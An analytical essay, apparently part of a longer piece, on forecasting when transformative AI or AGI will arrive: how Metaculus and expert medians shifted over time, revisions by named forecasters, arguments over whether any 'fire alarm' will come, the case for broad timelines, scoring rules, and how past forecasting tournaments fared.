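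The median forecast moved earlier between 2020 and 2023 either because forecasters saw evidence that transformative AI was closer than they had thought, or because different people were forecasting. The passing of years without transformative AI can't explain the change, because it only moves a median later.

The next change looks much more like the effect of time passing without an arrival. In the 19 months from July 2023 to February 2025, the forecast date for weakly general AI moved 21 months later, which is roughly what a constant hazard would produce. In the six months to August 2025, the date moved six months earlier, so something must have more than offset the continued lack of an arrival.

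Metaculus forecasters' median date for weakly general AI slipped by 16 months from August 2025 to July 2026, even though they had in effect become more optimistic about the speed of progress. In August 2025 they gave it a 25% chance of arriving by January 2026, a 50% chance by April 2027 and a 75% chance by June 2030. If we spread the probability evenly between those dates, about 36% of it fell before late July 2026. Since weakly general AI had not arrived by then, we can remove that share and rescale the rest, which gives a median of about July 2029. The actual median was nearly a year earlier.

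The same pattern is clearer for the other question, whose median was June 2033. By a similar calculation, the passage of time alone would have pushed that median to some time in 2034 by July 2026, but it moved earlier, to October 2032. These calculations are rough, partly because some forecasters may not have updated their entries.

Confusing the question about weakly general AI with the one about a general AI system can make a forecast seem to have slipped more than it did. The Lifeboat Foundation's headline called weakly general AI "human-like AI", so a reader who compared its 2026 date with the latest date for a general AI system would think the forecast had slipped by almost seven years in three years. The forecast for weakly general AI slipped by 31 months in three years, less than a constant hazard would produce.

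### How two forecasters changed their minds

Metaculus doesn't record why its median moved, but Kokotajlo and Lifland have given reasons for many of their revisions. The dates below are their medians for AGI, from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026).

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
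| November 2020 | 2030 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Kokotajlo's first two dates are rough reconstructions from the chances he gave for 2040.

His median forecast for AGI stayed at 2027 from December 2022 to January 2025. This is consistent if he thought AGI had almost no chance of arriving in those two years, because its absence would then have given him almost no reason to change his forecast.

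Over the next year, his median forecast moved about 41 months later, from the middle of 2027 to December 2030. The passing of a year without AGI explains little of that change. If he had given AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2025, removing that 10% would make the old 55th percentile the new median, which would be about seven months later if the forecast had the same shape as his 2026 one. He attributed the first part of the change to an argument that Lifland and a colleague had developed about the gap between doing well on benchmarks and doing real work. He added that a slowdown in the gains from training larger models had probably made him more receptive to it.

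Lifland moved his forecast from 2060 to 2031 in five steps, all toward earlier dates. If each step had been equally likely to go either way, there would have been a 1 in 16 chance of all five going the same way. In 2021 he gave transformative AI slightly more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, and by April 2025 he gave AGI more than a 50% chance of arriving by 2036. By Carlsmith's limit, he should have given at most about a 20% chance to his forecast rising that much. The rise was unlikely, but it doesn't prove he forecast badly, and he had some good reasons for it, such as AI systems doing much better than he had predicted on tests of mathematics and general knowledge.

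He partly attributes moving his forecast to 2035 in mid-2024 to a weaker reason, spending time around people with shorter timelines. In 2021 he had deliberately discounted such people's views, because he thought people who already expect AI soon are more likely to go into AI safety. Their opinions may contain evidence, but he could have foreseen that he would meet more of them.

He later moved his forecast from 2031 to 2035, first because of corrections to his team's model and then because of a new model. These revisions changed how he interpreted the evidence as much as they changed the evidence.

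Several newspapers reported that the team had delayed its forecast, but they compared different quantities. The 2027 in the title of *AI 2027* was roughly the year the team thought most likely, whereas Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 when the scenario came out. Some reports also mistook the new model's output with Lifland's settings for Kokotajlo's view. Kokotajlo's median moved by about two and a half years in nine months, which is still a large change.

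In 2026 the forecasts started to move earlier again. Kokotajlo's April update moved his forecast for an automated coder earlier, and in August Lifland and colleagues described their timelines as slightly shorter and based on better modelling and evidence. The passage of time without AGI can't explain a median moving earlier.

Ord worries that people will treat a named year as a deadline and dismiss the forecasters once it passes. In an essay for Forethought, he breaks down Kokotajlo's forecast by American presidential term, with a 28% chance of AGI in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later. If the current term ends in January 2029 without AGI, the chance for the next term rises from 35% to 49%, and the median moves from 2030 to early 2033.

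Kokotajlo gives a 72% chance that AGI won't arrive by January 2029, so he would hardly be discredited if it didn't. Someone who had trusted him and a sceptic equally, where the sceptic gave AGI only a 5% chance of arriving by then, should lower their confidence in Kokotajlo only from 50% to 43%.

A forecaster who names a firm deadline risks losing much more credibility. Ord quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who said in early 2025 that AI comparable to a country of geniuses would arrive "almost certainly no later than 2030". If "almost certainly" means a 95% chance and a sceptic puts the chance at 20%, reaching the end of 2030 without such AI should lower the same listener's confidence in Amodei from 50% to 6%.

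### When the question changes

Surveys show how much a forecast can depend on the wording of the question. In *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky cited a survey that randomly split AI researchers into two groups. One group gave an even chance that within 44 years machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. The other group, asked about every *occupation* instead, gave an even chance within 121 years.

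Yudkowsky took this as a sign that the researchers had no real estimate to give. A commenter offered a less extreme explanation. The second group had first estimated when several particular jobs would be automated, and may have felt obliged to give a later date for "all occupations" than for any of them. Under both explanations, the 77-year gap was not based on evidence about AI.

In later surveys by AI Impacts, the median date moved from 2059 in 2022 to 2047 in 2023, according to the Longterm Wiki. A year without major advances would have pushed the date later, so the 12-year shift probably reflects what researchers learned from ChatGPT and GPT-4, which OpenAI released in November 2022 and March 2023. But if researchers had already expected systems that good, part of the shift was the foreseeable kind that Carlsmith warns about.

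### Whether anyone would notice that AI was close

Yudkowsky doubts that forecasters can tell when transformative AI is getting closer, which all these revisions assume. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he supervised the first one.

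Yudkowsky's explanation is that people judge how far off a breakthrough is by whether they can see how to achieve it. If they can't, it feels as distant two years beforehand as fifty. Most experts also know less than the people on the leading project, and they imagine doing the remaining work with today's tools. At one conference, most of a panel of eminent researchers had agreed that AGI was far off. Yudkowsky asked the panel to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers.

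Wright and Fermi are hand-picked examples, and Yudkowsky acknowledges that people also said "decades away" when flight really was decades away. If experts are just as likely to say "fifty years" when a breakthrough is near as when it is far, their saying it isn't evidence for either. A forecaster should then keep their previous estimate rather than conclude that AGI is near.

A commenter on the essay compared the situation to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected number of rolls left is always 20, even just before the 1 comes up. Because the hazard is constant, the person rolling isn't wrong to miss that the end is near. Real research probably gives a little more warning than a die. Three months before his reactor worked, Fermi no longer thought nuclear energy was decades away, because he could see how to build it.

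Yudkowsky's title refers to his further claim that no event before AGI itself will make it socially safe for everyone to act as if AGI were near. He cites a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. He thinks a fire alarm works mainly by letting everyone know that nobody will look foolish for leaving. AI milestones can't do that, he argues, because people can always say a task was easier than it looked, as they did when a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997.

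Grace (2021) replied that fire alarms don't work that way even for fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, the person sitting with actors stayed put even though an alarm was ringing. She thinks people usually respond to danger gradually, as evidence and discussion build up and a few people risk embarrassment first. Concern about the ozone layer and early genetic engineering grew this way, without a single decisive moment. She agrees that fear of looking frightened makes people react too slowly, but concludes that they should correct for it as the evidence comes in, rather than act immediately on the grounds that no alarm will ever sound.

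Grace also points out that people build fire alarms, and that someone can commit in advance to leaving if one goes off. A forecaster can similarly write down now what they would conclude if, say, an AI system completed a year-long project. This helps them follow Carlsmith's rule, because if they expect such a system soon, they should already have raised their forecast.

Statements by leading AI researchers in 2026 fit parts of both Yudkowsky's and Grace's accounts. Yudkowsky expected the heads of major AI groups to keep dismissing the danger until the end, and thought the signs would have to be blatant before people felt free to say that AGI was even ten years away. But by 2026 Hassabis and Clark were openly forecasting AGI, or AI that could build its own successor, before the end of the decade. Their forecasts, and the gradual fall in survey and Metaculus dates since 2020, look more like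 Grace's slow escalation. Yudkowsky was right, however, that the signs would remain open to dispute, as informed people still disagreed in 2026 about whether AGI was decades away or already here.

The warnings don't prove that AGI is close. People who run AI companies have commercial reasons to say that their products will soon change the world, and researchers in the 1960s also confidently predicted human-level AI. Hassabis still sees basic problems left to solve, so he isn't yet in the position Fermi was in three months before his reactor worked.

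## How wide forecasts should be, and what past accuracy shows

Well-informed people in 2026 put transformative AI anywhere from next year to the end of the century or later. In *Broad Timelines*, his March 2026 essay for Forethought, Ord recommends that everyone else stop trying to work out which of them is right and adopt a distribution wide enough to include both short and long timelines.

He argues partly from the disagreement among experts. Anyone with a narrow forecast must believe that the experts outside its range are almost certainly wrong, yet in a dispute between equals the other person sees more clearly about half the time. The experts also come from different fields, and no one person is well placed to judge all their evidence.

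Ord also argues that the experts' own forecasts are wide, which is easy to miss if you hear only the median. Kokotajlo, who is famous for short timelines, considers 2028 the most likely year for AGI but gives only a 27% chance that it will exist by then. He gives a 10% chance that it will arrive within a year and a 10% chance that it will take more than 25 years. Ord thinks a policymaker who heard all this would conclude that Kokotajlo has no idea when AGI will arrive. Ord says this conclusion understates how informative the forecast is, but is a better summary than "4 years", which most people would take to mean three to five.

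Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. In a July 2026 interview, he said he leaves so much room for late dates because nobody knows how many more kinds of ability AI will need after it masters today's benchmarks. Reasoning models improved fastest in mathematics and code, where a computer can check each attempt, while an AI can't learn to run a profitable café by first running 100,000 unprofitable ones. But he said he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months.

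### How to compare widths

Ord describes his distribution as broader than Kokotajlo's, and it is about four times as wide in years. Relative to the expected wait, though, their widths are similar. The table compares them with a constant hazard and with Gott's rule.

| Forecast | 10% chance within | 50% chance within | 90% chance within | Last figure divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 1 year | 4 years | About 25 years | About 25 |
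| Ord | 3 years | 12 years | 100 years | 33 |
| Constant hazard of 5.6% a year | 1.8 years | 12 years | 40 years | 22 |
| Gott's rule, counting from 1956 | 8 years | 70 years | 630 years | 81 |

Even a forecaster who knew that the hazard was exactly 5.6% a year would have an 80% interval from under 2 years to 40 years. Anyone whose 80% interval spans less than a factor of 22 must expect the hazard to rise at some point. That may be reasonable, for example if they expect AI to speed up its own development, but it needs an argument.

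Relative to the wait, the width of Ord's interval is between the widths given by a constant hazard and by Gott's rule. This suits a forecaster who has some idea how high the hazard is but isn't sure.

### Objections to broad timelines

Experts may disagree partly because they are answering different questions. One reader of Ord's essay pointed out that his examples of transformative AI could arrive years apart. AI might double the rate of technological progress well before it could take over the world, so each milestone needs its own distribution. Ord admitted his milestones were vague, but he wanted to forecast the deadline for making AI safe. If he had used a precise milestone, such as AI that could do 99% of remote jobs, he would still have had to relate its date to that deadline.

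Combining answers to different questions can make forecasts look more uncertain than the forecasters are. Suppose all experts agree that AGI will arrive in 2035 and mass unemployment in 2045. If half of them are asked about AGI and half about unemployment, and their answers are treated as forecasts of the same event, they will appear to disagree by ten years.

But different definitions don't explain all of the disagreement between forecasters. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, all forecast when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs, and their medians were far apart. Their distributions still overlapped a good deal, and Ord thinks averaging the three would be a reasonable approach.

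Another reader, who gave a 50% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within five years, doubted that deferring to other experts should change much. Deferring made this reader's distribution a bit wider and the median somewhat later, but it also raised the chance of a very early date. The reader usually publishes numbers close to the ones they held before deferring, to avoid a cascade in which people defer to opinions already borrowed from others. If experts have already widened their forecasts to account for each other's views, averaging those forecasts counts the disagreement twice.

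Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the total variation in experts' forecasts came from individual experts' uncertainty and about half from disagreement among them. If that variation is measured as variance, the average of all the experts' distributions is about 1.4 times as wide as a typical expert's. The result covers many questions about AI and may not hold for AGI dates. If it does hold, someone who accepts Ord's argument from disagreement should widen a typical expert's forecast by about 40%.

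Averaging forecasts can also throw evidence away. Suppose two forecasters both start with a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Each then finds a different piece of evidence that is four times as likely if AGI is coming by that date as if it isn't, and each moves to 50%. Averaging their forecasts gives 50%, but someone who asks for their reasons can use both pieces of evidence and get 80%.

Weighting experts equally also ignores their track records. If one expert gives AGI by 2036 a 70% chance and another gives it 10%, equal weights produce a forecast of 40%. But suppose the first expert's earlier forecasts gave four times as much probability to what happened as the second's did. The weights should then be 80% and 20%, which raises the forecast to 58%.

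Ord argues that broad timelines don't allow people to assume whatever date they like. He compares a minister who does this to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year but carries on as normal because experts also find it credible that it won't erupt.

### What width costs

A forecaster can use the *logarithmic score* to measure how much they lose by being cautious. The score is the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Someone who was certain and right scores 0, and lower scores are worse. The table scores two forecasts of whether transformative AI will arrive by 2031.

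| Chance given | Score if it arrives | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | −0.36 | −1.20 |
| 35% | −1.05 | −0.43 |

The bolder forecaster gains 0.69 over the cautious one if transformative AI arrives and loses 0.77 if it doesn't. If the true chance is q, the bolder forecast therefore does better on average when

0.69 × q > 0.77 × (1 − q)

which requires q to be above about 53%. At a true chance of 60%, for example, the 70% forecast averages −0.70 and the 35% forecast −0.80. At 50%, the averages are −0.78 and −0.74.

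To lower a 70% chance of transformative AI by 2031 to 35%, a forecaster has to move their median later as well as widen the distribution. If the median stays before 2031, the chance of arrival by then stays above 50%, however wide the distribution is. Ord, whose median is 2038, gives only about a 1 in 5 chance of arrival within five years.

The harm from the wrong width alone is easier to see in a forecast of the date. Suppose the right forecast is a bell curve, and someone centers theirs correctly but gets the width wrong.

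| Stated width | Average points lost |
|---|---|
| A quarter of the right width | 6.1 |
| Half the right width | 0.8 |
| Twice the right width | 0.3 |
| Four times the right width | 0.9 |

Making a forecast too narrow hurts its accuracy much more than making it too wide by the same factor, so a forecaster who can't tell how wide to be should lean towards width. But a forecast that is four times too wide still gives the actual date, on average (taking the geometric mean), only 40% of the probability that the right forecast would have given it.

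These scores can't settle who was right about transformative AI, because it arrives only once. A listener who starts out trusting the bold and the cautious forecaster equally should be 67% confident in the bold one if transformative AI arrives by 2031, and 68% confident in the cautious one if it doesn't. People can learn more only from forecasters' records on other questions.

### Old forecasts of the date

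In a 2012 study, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, going back to the early decades of the field. The predicted dates tended to cluster 15 to 25 years after the predictions were made.

Always predicting AGI in twenty years looks bad, since that prediction was wrong in the 1960s. It also suggests that people choose a date near enough to be interesting but too far off for anyone to hold them to it. A more charitable explanation is that AGI has a constant 3.4% chance of arriving each year, which always gives a median wait of 20 years. But at that rate, the chance of getting from 1956 to 2026 without AGI was only 9%, so this explanation requires a fairly unlikely outcome.

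The habit lasted into the deep learning era. In 2017, staff at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute drew their probability distributions for when AGI would arrive. According to one participant, the medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle value, 2034, was 17 years away. Some current forecasts don't fit the pattern. Kokotajlo's median is 4 years away and Ord's is 12, although Ord's is for transformative AI rather than AGI.

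Cotra's more elaborate 2020 report on *biological anchors* estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI by comparing it with the human brain and with evolution, then projected when someone could afford that much. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, a February 2026 blog post read on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026), Scott Alexander says that she foresaw the present AI boom and that events have supported her on most points where her contemporaries challenged her. But he thinks her main forecast, with AGI centred on the 2050s, is no longer plausible. He says current opinion ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

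Cotra's report shows that someone can be right about what drives AI progress and still get the date badly wrong. Suppose two forecasters agree that transformative AI will arrive once effective compute has grown a millionfold. One who expects effective compute to grow twelvefold a year will predict that this takes under 6 years, while one who expects it to grow threefold a year will predict almost 13.

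AGI hasn't arrived, so Alexander's verdict compares an old forecast with newer ones, and the newer ones don't all agree. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median of 2050, but that assumes AGI arrives before 2100, which the experts gave an 80% chance. Without the assumption, their figures imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050 and 60% by 2065, for a median of about 2057, though multiplying group medians is only approximate. This puts the panel's median in the 2050s, like Cotra's, so if she was wrong, the panel is too.

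### The tournament of 2022

The best-designed test so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which began in 2022 with 169 superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. They answered 172 questions about threats to humanity and tried to persuade each other. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers, and the organisers reported the scores in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*.

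Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability they gave to the actual results on three benchmarks, and to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025.

| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
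| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If the four outcomes were independent, they would favour the specialists over the superforecasters by about 65 to 1. Scores on such tests tend to rise together, so the true ratio must be much lower, but the specialists did better on all four.

The forecasters were too optimistic about some technologies. For the price of green hydrogen in 2024, the median forecast was $3.50 a kilogram among specialists and $4.50 among superforecasters, but the actual price was $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. Correcting all their forecasts for excessive caution would have made these ones less accurate.

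Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But the typical individual couldn't beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. These rules did well partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. AI benchmark scores have changed quickly, so a forecaster shouldn't conclude that "no change" is a good rule for AI.

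Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation compared with a typical individual's forecast. This supports Ord's advice to take other people's forecasts seriously. However, the pooled forecasts didn't outperform simply extending the trend, and pooling can't remove an error that nearly everyone shares, as in the AI forecasts.

The next group of questions will resolve in 2030. In one of them, participants forecast whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%.

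### The panel since 2025

The same institute now repeatedly surveys a panel of experts and superforecasters, who have continued to underestimate benchmark progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's late-2025 survey, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% on a set of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

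The miss is smaller than it sounds. A reader noted that the set contained only 15 problems, so 33% means five of them. Earlier models had each solved one, three different problems in all, so GPT-5.2 added two to the total AI systems had solved.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about time horizons at an 80% success rate. The longest at the start of the survey was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Measured in doublings, that was nearly nine tenths of the growth the median expert expected by December. METR had evaluated an early version of the model in March, so part of the surprise came from a delay in publishing rather than sudden progress.

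The median expert also gave an even chance of an 8-hour horizon by 2030, while the median superforecaster said 2028. Reaching 8 hours from 3.1 takes 1.4 doublings, which would happen around the start of 2027 at seven months per doubling, the slower of the rates considered earlier. The experts were therefore predicting a severe slowdown within months. They may be right, but their similar forecast about the programming problems proved wrong almost immediately.

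### Whether stated ranges were wide enough

Most of these results concern medians or single probabilities. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* has more direct evidence about width, from a survey of 421 people who forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. They could add an 80% interval to each answer. If the intervals were well calibrated, about 80% of them should contain the true value.

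| Question | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
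| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73.0% |

Across the five benchmarks combined, 81% of the intervals contained the result, compared with 65% for revenue and public concern. So these forecasters were about as uncertain as they should have been about benchmarks, but overconfident about AI's effects on the world. Transformative AI is defined by its effects, which is a reason to use a wider interval for it than benchmark trends alone would suggest.

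This evidence is weaker than the number of respondents, 421, suggests. Everyone who answered a given question was predicting the same outcome, so there were seven tests rather than hundreds. Fewer than half of the respondents to each question gave a valid interval. The forecasts also covered only one year, and nobody has shown that people who choose good intervals for one year choose good ones for twenty.

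Many respondents also underestimated revenue growth. They started from an outdated figure and extrapolated two- or threefold annual growth, but actual growth was nearly fivefold. One participant wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that they had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

### AI 2027 and other bold forecasts

Unlike panels, which have underestimated the pace of AI progress, *AI 2027* overestimated it. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the scenario's creators estimated that the quantities they could measure had advanced in 2025 at about 65% of the predicted pace.

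If that ratio held, a milestone that the scenario places at the end of 2027, 32 months after publication, would arrive after 49 months, around May 2029. But the ratio may not hold. In the scenario, AI speeds up AI research, so a small delay in starting that process could become a large one.

The 65% also combines very different results. The scenario's worst miss was on how much AI speeds up programmers, partly because the AI Futures Project team overestimated how much AI was already helping in early 2025. They made that mistake because they published before a METR study found that AI tools slowed developers down. But one of the graders said in a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts that revenue was ahead of the scenario.

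Grading a scenario differs from scoring a forecast. Lifland said in the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026) that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, and that every added detail makes a story less likely to come true. The scenario's dates roughly followed Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing, so someone who shared his later distribution in April 2025 would have thought events would probably run behind it.

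Bolder forecasts than this have failed. The review *2025 in AI predictions* lists a programmer who was willing to bet up to $100,000 that a particular project would have AGI by the end of 2025. Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, that year. Neither happened, so the tournament and the panel don't show that predicting earlier dates is always safer.

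### Whom to trust about later dates

Results like these have not yet given forecasters good reason to favor short or long timelines. Epoch AI compared scores on the 2025 survey's benchmark questions between respondents who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 and those who expected it later. The second group scored slightly better, but the difference was well within what chance would produce (p = 0.39).

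One reason is that people with very different timelines may expect the same benchmark scores. Erdil has argued for multi-decade timelines, but a forecaster who shares that view need not expect scores to rise slowly, because they may consider benchmarks a poor measure of progress towards AGI. Such a forecaster could predict every score correctly for years without providing evidence for or against their date for AGI.

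The Forecasting Research Institute found something similar in its tournament. It divided participants into quarters by their accuracy on the 38 questions and compared their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and those estimates were all close to zero. The comparison concerned risk, not the date of AGI, but it gives little reason to adopt the long-term forecasts of the most accurate short-term forecasters.

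### Testing the rules on past waits

None of these exercises was designed to test reasoning about position in time. They scored people's answers without separating those based on Gott's rule from those based on a prior like Davidson's or on a trend. Griffiths and Tenenbaum's experiment did test predictions from elapsed time, but only for familiar things such as lifespans.

Davidson suggests a check using the technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important. A proper test would extend this check to all of these rules, applying each one with only what was known at the time and scoring the results alongside the predictions of experts from the period. The list of technologies would have to include ambitions that were never achieved, or every rule that predicts long waits would look too pessimistic.

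The history of AI can't replace such a test. In 1976, when the field was 20 years old, Gott's rule would have put the chance of AGI by 2026 at 71%, and Davidson's formula, with a first-trial probability of 1/300, would have put it at 14%. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2026, Gott's rule scores −1.25 and Davidson's formula scores −0.15. But Davidson chose his numbers in 2021, already knowing that decades of research had failed to produce AGI. A rule that gave AGI no chance would also have scored better than either, with a perfect 0.
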